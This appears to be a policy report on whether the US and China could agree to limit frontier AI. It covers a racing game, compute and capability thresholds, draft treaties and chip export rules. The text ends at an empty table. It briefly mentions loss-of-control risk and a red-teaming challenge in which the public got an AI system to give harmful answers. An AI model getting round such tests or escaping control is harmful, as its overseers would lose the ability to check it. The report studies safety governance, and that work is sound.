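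Writing in 2025, Leicht argued that Washington wanted little from other countries on AI governance. Most frontier developers were American, so the US government could change how they worked mostly through its own laws. It had no AI standard that it wanted other countries to adopt, and it had become unwilling to make even small concessions to allies. Leicht does not analyze China's internal politics, but he thinks a Chinese initiative without equal American support would fail, because countries that depend on American chips and models would be afraid to join. Middle powers have little leverage over either country, and if they proposed limits, the leaders might suspect them of trying to catch up.

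Checking compliance would add to the burden of an agreement. Past agreements on civilian technology mostly did not require parties to share anything that mattered to national security. An AI agreement might require a party to reveal how much computation it used to train a model, or to give outsiders access to the model, at a time when governments have begun to guard both. Leicht accepts that researchers have made verification more feasible, but not that they have made it acceptable to governments that suspect each other of spying.

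If he is right, we should expect governments to reject limits even when they admit the danger, and the leader and the follower to do so for different reasons. Their statements from September to November 2026 closely fit this prediction.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called for developers around the world to slow frontier AI development and said this would require cooperation with China. He also wanted democracies to keep as large a lead as possible and the United States to keep restricting China's access to chips, according to Enikos' *Κίνα*, a Greek summary of reporting by the Guardian. A Chinese official could agree with everything Amodei wrote about the danger and still reject the offer, because China would have to slow down and stay behind.

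Beijing did turn it down two days later, through the foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, whom Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) quotes. In The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia says that China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause on American companies' terms and regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability". But Guo was softer the day after his first remarks, calling for prompt safeguards to keep AI from getting out of control and for a global framework centred on the United Nations, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). China seems to want rules, as long as the United States does not write them and they do not freeze the current ranking.

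American statements reflect the country's lead in AI and its wish to keep it. On 29 September, four days after the two governments announced their dialogue, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told the Los Angeles Times in May that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on AI governance. He said they believed the race has one winner, so the country must speed up to make sure it wins.

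Chinese officials may not be racing the United States to AGI. Scott Kennedy, of the same think tank, says they see several AI races and care most about spreading AI through manufacturing and the rest of the economy. If so, Beijing could reasonably tell Washington that the danger comes from an American pursuit of AGI, and that Americans should be the ones to stop. But some Chinese companies openly want AGI too. Mint reports that the co-founder of one of them, Z.AI, told his staff in July that they would spend the next two years on systems that can improve themselves, and would also invest heavily in safety.

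American and Chinese interests partly overlap. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia, a consultancy in Beijing, told the Guardian that Amodei and the Chinese government had more in common than one might assume. China's latest safety framework, for example, covers autonomous AI agents and the still hypothetical case of a system that improves itself. The two governments have also agreed on things that require little of them, such as the incident channel and the promise about nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may be near the most the relationship allows. He said in VOA's report that the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

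Governments can also change their minds about what is in their interest. Xiao points out that the great powers of the nineteenth century often considered colonies essential, as few states would today. Leicht's claim that the United States needs little from other countries is true of many problems, such as the effects of chatbots on American children, but not of an engineered pathogen or an escaped system that starts abroad. He agrees that international action would be the best way to prevent many of the worst harms. His argument is about what governments currently want, so it would lose force if they came to expect those harms.

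### A small game about restraint

Game theory gives a way to think about how much their expectations would have to change. In a simple game, two states each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to restrain their frontier AI development or to race. If both restrain, each gets 3 points. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. Whenever at least one state races, there is also a probability *r* of a catastrophe that takes 20 points from both, which lowers each state's average score by 20*r*.

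The table gives one state's average score for two values of *r*.

| This state's choice | Other restrains, *r* = 5% | Other races, *r* = 5% | Other restrains, *r* = 20% | Other races, *r* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | −1 | 3 | −4 |
| Race | 4 | 0 | 1 | −3 |

When the risk *r* is 5%, each state scores higher by racing, whatever the other does. In this prisoner's dilemma, both states race and score 0, although they could have scored 3 each by restraining. Against a state that restrains, racing scores 5 − 20*r*, which is more than 3 as long as *r* is below 10%.

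The problem changes above 10%. At 20%, a state that expects the other to hold back gets 3 points if it does the same and 1 if it races. Mutual restraint is then stable, because neither side gains by breaking it alone. But mutual racing is also stable, because a state that expects the other to race gets −4 if it holds back and −3 if it races. The two states can therefore be stuck in a race even though both would prefer mutual restraint.

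Each state's choice then depends on what it expects the other to do. Let *p* be the probability that the other state holds back. Holding back is the better choice if *p* is greater than 1/(20*r* − 1). This threshold falls as the risk *r* rises, but it never reaches zero. It is one-third when the risk is 20% and about 71% when the risk is 12%.

Two states will both hold back only if each puts the risk above 10% and is fairly confident that the other does too. If A puts the risk at 20% and B puts it at 5%, B will race whatever A does. If A knows this, it will also race, even though it expects a worse outcome than B does. Public statements therefore matter even when they are insincere. If Beijing believes Trump when he says the danger is a hoax, it should expect the United States to race.

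Each side currently has reasons to expect the worst of the other. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the Los Angeles Times that Americans in the AI community can hardly believe that China is not focused on AGI, and wonder whether its talk of practical applications hides a secret programme "in the mountains somewhere". Sullivan's remark about a trap describes the same suspicion on the Chinese side. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026), published a week before the September summit, said in its headline that the two countries "each see the other as the problem".

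The numbers in the game are arbitrary, and the 10% threshold depends on the size of the loss. If a catastrophe meant a loss of 200 points instead of 20, racing would stop being the dominant choice at a risk of 1%. Someone thinking of extinction would probably choose an even larger loss. So two officials could agree on the probability of a disaster and still disagree about whether to race.

The game also leaves out several things that could make coordination easier or harder. Realists, the most pessimistic of the schools Xiao describes, think states care about their own gains and also about gaining more than their rivals. If each state subtracts half of its rival's score from its own, racing stays dominant until the risk reaches 35%. If each cares only about the difference between the scores, racing is always dominant.

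Repetition, by contrast, favours restraint, and institutionalists, who are more hopeful about cooperation, put much weight on it. At a risk of 5%, cheating on a partner who restrains brings 4 points now instead of 3. If the partner then races for ever, the cheat gets 0 in every later round. Cheating therefore gains nothing overall as long as each round has at least a one-in-four chance of being followed by another. This holds only if the partner notices the cheating and no single round of racing is enough for a decisive lead or a catastrophe. States can also link AI to other issues. In the same example, a trade penalty worth more than 1 point would remove the gain from cheating.

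Some of the game's omissions are specific to AI. It treats the two states as identical, although the United States leads. It gives each state only two choices, whereas an actual agreement could limit some kinds of work and permit others. It leaves out third countries and the companies that would do the racing. It also assumes that the risk disappears entirely if both states hold back, and that one racer is as dangerous as two. The game still shows why a government that is neither foolish nor indifferent to the danger might refuse to restrain itself, though it can't be used to estimate how likely an agreement is.

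### Opinions change faster than treaties

Governments may also change their estimates of the risk during negotiations, which Leicht considers an even larger obstacle than their current disagreements. An international agreement takes months or years to negotiate, and in that time governments may reconsider more than once which risks are real and which benefits they are unwilling to miss. By the end, they might all reject a compromise that would have suited them at the start.

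Leicht's example is the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021 as a technical law on product safety, and few politicians outside the field paid much attention. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, well into the negotiations. Voters had now heard of AI, and it became a matter of economic policy with some implications for security. Ministers and heads of government took over from specialist officials. They had little reason to trust bargains that the officials had struck for different purposes, so they reopened them. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT, and according to Leicht the Act almost failed.

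The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, a little over three years after it was proposed, with a chapter on general-purpose models that the first draft lacked. This supports Leicht's claim that a change of opinion reopens old bargains, but it also shows that negotiators can sometimes make new ones. However, the EU has a parliament and a court, and its members can pass such a law by majority vote. Washington and Beijing share no such institutions, and a treaty between them would need the consent of both.

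The US-China record gives Leicht stronger support. In Geneva, the Americans wanted to discuss loss of control and the Chinese resisted. By 24 September 2026 the roles had reversed, with Xi urging safeguards at the White House and Trump resisting curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that they kept to those positions in Shenzhen. The last phase of the INF Treaty talks took 33 months. An AI negotiation of that length ending at the Shenzhen meeting would have begun before the Geneva talks and continued through a change of US president, while the two sides almost completely swapped arguments.

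Elections and disputes over other subjects can interrupt talks even if nobody's view of AI changes. Sullivan says he advised the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue and that they were not particularly interested. Two years passed between the Geneva meeting and the agreement to hold another dialogue. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, had warned soon after Geneva that the United States and China could not fully separate AI from the rest of their relationship.

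Rapid changes of opinion can also help coordination. In spring 2026, a single new model, Anthropic's Mythos, alarmed both capitals enough to restart talks that Washington had neglected for more than a year. Leicht had expected such a wake-up call to become less likely as officials grew used to progress in AI. The speed of these changes is a reason to doubt that a long and detailed negotiation would survive intact, but it does not show that governments will never want one. Leicht concludes that researchers should prepare narrow proposals for use in a crisis.

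Of the four explanations, interests explain the most, including why China rejected a slowdown while its own regulator was warning of a struggle for control, and why both governments accepted a channel that limits nothing. Disbelief also matters, especially in Washington, because the game's threshold depends on how much risk a government sees. Speed helps explain why results have been thin and easy to reverse. The separation between the professions probably made the available proposals worse, but better ones are unlikely to have changed the outcome in Geneva.

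### Is it still a niche subject?

As a political concern, AI risk is no longer left largely to specialists. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) notes, and AI came up each time. In November, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, and said this could not wait until 2027, according to VOA. Two years earlier, hardly anyone outside a small circle of researchers and campaigners was asking for that.

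The detailed work is still niche. Presidents and foreign ministries argue about whether to slow down or regulate AI at all, but rarely about how a limit would work. Even the modest incident channel raises questions that few people outside the field have considered. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that each government would have to require its own companies to report serious incidents before the two governments could agree on which ones to share.

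## What would an agreement limit, and when would the limits end?

A limit on frontier AI has to apply to something that officials in two countries could measure separately and get the same answer. Nobody can measure danger directly, so each proposal limits a stand-in for it, much as the INF Treaty limited missiles by their range. The main candidates are training computation, the size of chip clusters, a model's measured capabilities, research on better methods, the release of models, and the use of AI to do AI research. Some of these are easy to measure but soon stop tracking the danger, while others track it closely but are hard to measure.

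### Training compute and chip clusters

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. Anyone who knows how many chips ran, how fast and for how long can calculate it. An H100, the Nvidia chip used as a standard unit in this field, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in realistic use. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, although this is only an observed pattern.

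Proposals differ widely on where to set the threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists suggestions for international agreements ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a 10,000-fold difference. Domestic rules have been more lenient. The EU's AI Act treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk, and a Biden executive order, since revoked, required reports for models above 10²⁶ FLOP.

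A limit on training compute doesn't cover other sources of capability, such as better data or extra computation when the model answers. It also becomes outdated quickly. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could match today's 10²⁴ FLOP training run with only 10²² FLOP.

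One advantage of limiting chip clusters is that chips are physical objects. They are expensive, few companies make them, and large data centres are hard to hide. But a cluster has many uses besides training, and its size doesn't show how it is being used. The limit would also become outdated as quickly as a compute limit. If the largest safe cluster today had 16 chips, the equivalent would be about five chips after one year and less than one after three.

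### Measured capabilities

A limit on capabilities would address the danger more directly, and OpenAI proposed one in November 2026. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked developers to agree not to cross certain limits until they could understand and monitor their models better, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. He did not say what the first limit should be or when it should start. Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed an evolving limit on how far AI may surpass human capabilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

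Both proposals use perplexity as one of the measures. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and a lower score is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among ten equally likely continuations. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI has published its progress on the measure even though this is competitively sensitive.

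Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, so it reflects improvements in algorithms. A limit on perplexity would therefore not need lowering every year as a compute cap does. But the score depends on the test text, and a model that has seen the text will score too well, so an outside body would have to keep the text secret and run the test. Further training can also teach a model to use tools or work through a problem in steps, which may make it more dangerous without making it better at predicting text.

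Developers can also test for specific dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers generally consider such testing an immature science. Small changes in a question's wording can alter the results, and nobody can foresee every way a model might do harm. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that cannot answer questions about biology is probably safe in that respect, but one that can answer them may still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. A controlled trial with amateurs would be far more convincing but also far harder to run.

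Capability limits are also hard to apply in time, because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do. Developers have to train a model before they can test it, and by then any dangerous system already exists. For this reason, Scher and colleagues settled on limiting compute, although they would have preferred to limit capabilities.

### Research, release and automation

Scher and colleagues want to restrict research because AI methods can improve even when nobody uses more chips. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed for a given capability about sevenfold. A successful limit on research would therefore keep the other limits effective for longer. However, research has no natural unit to limit. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Officials could count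 them, but one person may have the idea that matters. American law is another obstacle. According to Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, classifying AI research would be a "classic prior restraint", a government ban imposed before publication, which American courts seldom permit.

A model's release is easy to observe, because a company that wants customers has to announce it. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* proposes giving trusted defenders of critical infrastructure first access to new models, and making any decision to block a release temporary and as reversible as possible. Such a rule stays useful as long as regulators update the tests, but it does not cover what a developer does with a model internally or what a thief could do with it. In June 2026, an article in Persuasion called for a global moratorium on superintelligence, partly because checks before release do little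 about companies that are openly trying to build it.

Automated AI research, in which AI systems help to build their successors, is the newest candidate for a limit. Pachocki warned that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027, faster than monitoring improves. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes thresholds at which such automation is likely to pose severe risks. Companies that passed one would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Someone would first have to quantify the automation. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) recommends confidential quarterly reports to the US government on auditable measures of automation, with any material change disclosed within four business days. One such measure might be the share of experiments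 that run without a person's approval, but companies organise their work differently and could easily redefine what counts as an experiment.

A waiting period is simpler to count. On 30 November, Dario Amodei suggested that developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build a more advanced successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A 90-day wait would limit a company to about four generations of models a year, however fast its systems worked. The rule would therefore restrict development more as automation improved, whereas a fixed compute cap restricts it less and less. The weak point of a waiting period is the definition of a new model, since a company could make many small updates and call none of them new.

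### The draft by Scher and colleagues

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) combines several of these limits. It is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence (ASI), defined as an AI with such superhuman cognitive ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so anyone who exceeds the draft's training limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build ASI. Article I forbids the parties to develop ASI or to let anyone in their jurisdiction do so. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the parties need not enforce the ban on states outside the agreement, but they must assist, or at least not impede, reasonable efforts to do so.

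| Activity | Amount | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Training a model | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring, with approved methods only |
| Training a model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, apart from authorised exceptions |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited, apart from authorised exceptions |
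| Keeping chips together or networked | Above the capacity of 16 H100s | Only in declared and monitored facilities |

The 10²⁴ limit is about a third of the compute that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, so companies could not repeat some training runs they had already done when the draft appeared. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous, and because better methods would let a run of that size produce more capable models over time. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models exceeded the limit. People could keep using those models, but the separate limit on further training would prevent large changes to them. The chip limit supports the other limits because a developer with no more than sixteen H100s would need two years to reach the prohibited amount of compute. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the chip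 limit would affect few hobbyists.

The research restrictions cover work that would make general AI more capable or the agreement harder to verify. The parties would monitor such research partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues want to leave room for narrow applications. The agreement's technical staff could authorise exceptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety tests, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

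Two bodies would run the agreement. The Executive Council, initially only the United States and China, would set policy by consensus. The Coalition Technical Body, under a director-general, would propose changes to the thresholds and keep the list of approved methods, subject to a veto by either Council member. The director-general could change a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

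These vetoes would protect each power from changes that suited the other. They would also let either one stop the technical body from lowering a threshold that better methods had made too high. American and Chinese inspectors must both give written approval for every training run above 10²² FLOP, and the draft does not restrict their grounds for refusal. Either government could therefore block a medium-sized run in the other's country without showing that it was dangerous.

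### A conditional treaty and an audit-based model

Scholefield and colleagues propose a looser treaty. Developers could continue training above a compute threshold, but only under strict oversight. Auditors would examine their models, information security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* names loss of control as one of those risks.

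The draft by Scher and colleagues would stop large-scale training until there are good reasons to think it safe, whereas the conditional treaty would let it continue until the institutes find that it is too dangerous. Countries would lose much less under the conditional treaty if the danger turned out to be small, but it relies heavily on tests that Scholefield and colleagues themselves consider immature. Their list of places with such institutes, from early 2025, includes the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, but not China. Beijing would be very unlikely to let that network stop a Chinese training run unless China had a seat on it.

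In November 2026, the legal scholars Craig Martin and Michael Kelly published a two-part argument for US-China cooperation. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. In the small game earlier in this report, restraint was rational only if both states judged the risk of catastrophe to be high enough and expected each other to hold back. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* claims that states can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways they can verify, report and have independently audited.

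An audit-based model can regulate how a developer works as well as how much compute it uses. Auditors could check, for example, whether a company ran the required tests, secured its AI model and reported the results. These requirements would not go out of date every time an algorithm improved. But auditors need a standard to audit against, and a company could meet a weak one and still build a dangerous system. Auditing therefore doesn't remove the need to decide what is too dangerous, and somebody would still need the power to act when a company failed an audit.

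### What the limits might cost

Amodei opposes a full pause because AI has great benefits, he thinks it can be built safely, and authoritarian states might otherwise build it first. Scher and colleagues reply that people could keep using existing models and that the exceptions would protect useful applications. Exceptions work better for uses officials already know about. Officials could make an exception for a system that reads X-rays, but probably not for a general model that might turn out to be good at medicine among many other things.

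A pause could also hold back safety research. Some companies hope that AI systems will soon do much of the work on alignment, which means making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. If they are right, a short pause close to the frontier might be enough. Scher and colleagues think early systems may be unable to solve alignment, or may not be trustworthy enough to help, so they want an agreement that could last for decades. Nobody has built these systems yet, so the disagreement will be hard to settle in advance.

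Limits could also preserve one country's advantage. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, but Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their agreement. Both objections have some merit, because each country would keep its existing models and chips, which favours the leader, but neither could train anything larger. One possible reply to China's objection is that DeepSeek had already exceeded the 10²⁴ limit, so Chinese companies could do anything the agreement allowed American companies to do.

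States could avoid a frozen ranking by agreeing to declare large training runs in advance instead of limiting them. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* calls this a weaker bargain than a cap on capabilities, but still a useful one. It would let both countries continue training and spare them some nasty surprises. But a leading country that expected a lasting and decisive advantage from its next model would have little reason to warn its rival.

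An agreement could also concentrate power. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse central control of chips and the tracking of researchers, but reply that without an agreement, between one and ten people might control a superintelligence, which would be far worse. This is a good answer for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but anyone who doubts it would see new surveillance with little benefit. If companies design their own limits, established firms could choose thresholds that suit them. Fist and colleagues therefore want any policy to avoid concentrating power in a few companies or penalising the more cautious laboratories and countries.

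### When would the limits end?

A pause with no test for ending it might never end, or it might end on a date unrelated to the danger. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting their limits, including an alignment field with a record of success over several years, a consensus that its methods would work on ASI, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, globally monitored AI project. They leave open how anyone would decide that these conditions had been met.

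Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studies this problem for a cap on training compute that China and the NATO countries have signed. A relaxation condition is a test that raises the cap when passed, and a termination condition ends the agreement permanently. Both depend on why the parties signed. They might fear loss of control, engineered pandemics, a failure of nuclear deterrence or mass unemployment, and progress on one of these may not help with the others. China's security minister, for example, counts threats to the political regime among the main risks of AI, so a test of whether humans can control a model might not satisfy him.

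Existing treaties offer little help. None of those that Finke surveyed has a test for having achieved its purpose. They mostly set a duration and rules for leaving:

- **START (1991):** The treaty on long-range nuclear weapons had a 15-year term, with a possible five-year extension. A party could leave after extraordinary events, on the same terms as under the INF Treaty.
- **Washington Naval Treaty (1922):** A party could end the treaty after about 14 years with two years' notice, and needed no reason. Japan did so at the first opportunity, giving notice in December 1934. Finke's paper mistakenly puts this at the end of a 24-year period.
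- **Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968):** The first term was 25 years, and the parties later extended the treaty indefinitely. North Korea withdrew in 2003, but many other parties do not recognise the withdrawal.
- **Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972):** It had no end date, but the United States left in 2002 because it wanted missile defences that the treaty prohibited.
- **Biological Weapons Convention (1972):** It also has no end date. Nobody has withdrawn, although several parties have accused others of breaking it.
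- **Paris Agreement (2015):** A party can leave with a year's notice once three years have passed. The United States has used this clause twice.

Even if a treaty has no exit clause, the general law of treaties allows the parties to end it at any time if they all agree. One party can also sometimes leave after an unforeseen and fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks a member might be able to leave on this ground if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

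Finke grades seven arrangements on four criteria, listed here from most to least heavily weighted. The first is accuracy, which means that the condition tracks the real risk even if companies try to game it. The second is how much freedom it leaves each state. The third is verifiability, which means that the parties can tell when the condition has been met. The fourth is whether earlier treaties offer a successful precedent.

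| Arrangement | Accuracy | Verifiability | State freedom | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
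| Conditions specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

A medium grade seems too high for the absence of incidents as a condition for ending the limits, because the models in use during a pause would be weaker than those being held back, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident on purpose. A fixed end date would let companies prepare to rush development as soon as it passed.

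Preparedness, which covers safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, is the only condition graded high for accuracy. But its tests can mislead too. In one case Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. An agreement that relied on the first result would have raised its cap too early.

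Finke proposes imposing the cap first and working out the conditions later. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose tests covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the tests by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A party could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took to construct. Finke would drop the right to withdraw if no country outside the agreement could realistically build frontier AI.

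Finke does not assume a ban on research and accepts that AI would keep improving, so a fixed compute cap would become less restrictive over the five-year term. If methods improved threefold each year, a 10²⁴ FLOP run at the end of the term would be equivalent to a run of about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods. The cap would in effect be 243 times looser by the time the parties first voted on whether to relax it.

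The two designs also differ in what happens if the parties disagree. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the thresholds stay where they are until the Council agrees to change them, so either power could keep them in place. Under Finke's plan, the limits expire unless the parties agree to extend them, so a state that wanted to resume development could block an extension. Finke suggests that a chosen group of parties could approve the next phase if unanimity seemed too unlikely. A government more worried about AI than about falling behind will prefer limits that stay in place by default, while one more worried about falling behind will want them to expire. But Washington and Beijing largely swapped positions on AI safety between 2024 and 2026, so neither can be sure which default it would want in five years. That uncertainty might make it easier for them to agree on one now.

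## Who would have to take part, and what would they want in return?

How many countries an agreement needs depends on what it limits. A developer with 750 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues, in about fifteen days, but would need more than four years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Many countries could install 750 chips, so a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would work only if nearly all of them cooperated. A limit on only the largest training runs could start with the few states that own the chips, make them or host the companies that use them.

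### Where the computing power is

In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China, and about 18% in the rest of the world. China's share includes the chips it makes itself. Commentators still quote older shares of 75% for the United States and 15% for China, which match those in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). That study counted only the performance of large AI supercomputers, so China's lower share in the new estimate doesn't show that it has lost ground.

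A count by owner gives China an even smaller share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies at just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. Smuggling could explain most of the difference between the two counts. Epoch AI's median estimate is that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by then, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Google owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total, so the total is about 20 million. The smuggled chips would therefore add about three percentage points to China's share.

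If compute were all that mattered, only the United States would have to take part. China has to take part mainly because its developers are the closest rivals to American ones. It also makes its own AI chips, but not yet enough to do without foreign suppliers. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory.

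### Suppliers and hosts

The United States designs most of the leading chips but depends on other countries to make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and Japan supplies specialised materials and equipment. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that each item that nuclear exporters jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. If the Netherlands or Taiwan stayed out of an agreement and sold to anyone, the parties could not control where new chips went.

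Some countries matter because foreigners rent chips there. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips after the United States restricted sales to China. Chinese companies could not legally buy the best chips, but apparently they could rent time on them in a neighbouring country. A company could get around an AI agreement the same way, by training a forbidden model in a state that had not joined.

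### How soon outsiders could matter

A state outside the agreement may not need to train its own models, because some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The lag could be different for biology or AI research, which the estimate doesn't cover.

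If the parties stopped at some level of capability while their companies kept releasing older models, and the lag stayed the same, outsiders would have cyber capabilities close to that level in little more than half a year. Going further would take them much longer, because they would need their own researchers and large clusters. The parties could therefore slow outsiders considerably by restricting what their own companies release. Such a rule would hurt Z.ai more than an American company that sells access to a closed model, so Beijing would probably want something in exchange.

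### American chip export rules after November 2026

The most obvious thing Washington could offer is relief from its export controls. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, tightened them with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop companies from evading existing restrictions by renting chips in third countries.

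The new rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or certain other countries, such as Russia and Iran. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates to about 750 H100s. Splitting the work between linked data centres doesn't avoid the licence requirement. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also cover chips already installed abroad, if the operator starts using them to serve such customers. Operators that were already serving these customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

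Where the chips go also matters. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) says suppliers already needed licences for about 40 countries. BIS has added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies operating there. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities. The rule also formally repeals most of the Biden administration's three-tier plan for chip exports, including its control on exporting certain model weights.

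Direct sales to China have followed a separate policy since January 2026. BIS now considers applications for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, whereas it used to presume refusal. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments may not exceed half the number sold to American customers for domestic use, and a third party must test the chips in the United States. The H200 is a second-tier product but still the best China may buy, as Bessent confirmed in The Straits Times.

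Beijing has been slow to accept the offer. BIS approved the export of 879,868 such chips to companies linked to China, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to a congressional report described in Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* (2026). But about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China, and Nvidia stopped shipping them in November without explanation. China had largely refused deliveries even before that, according to Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University, cited in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

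Looser chip restrictions may therefore be worth less to the Chinese government than its complaints suggest. Chinese technology companies would like more Nvidia chips, but the government wants them to buy from Huawei. The government might still accept the newest chips, which Washington has not offered, or the machines to make its own chips. The commerce ministry promised countermeasures in response to the November rule, which shows that the government still cares about the restrictions.

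### What each group could ask for

The requests in this table are inferences from each group's position, and a government might open negotiations with quite different ones.

| Group | What it controls | What it might ask for | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
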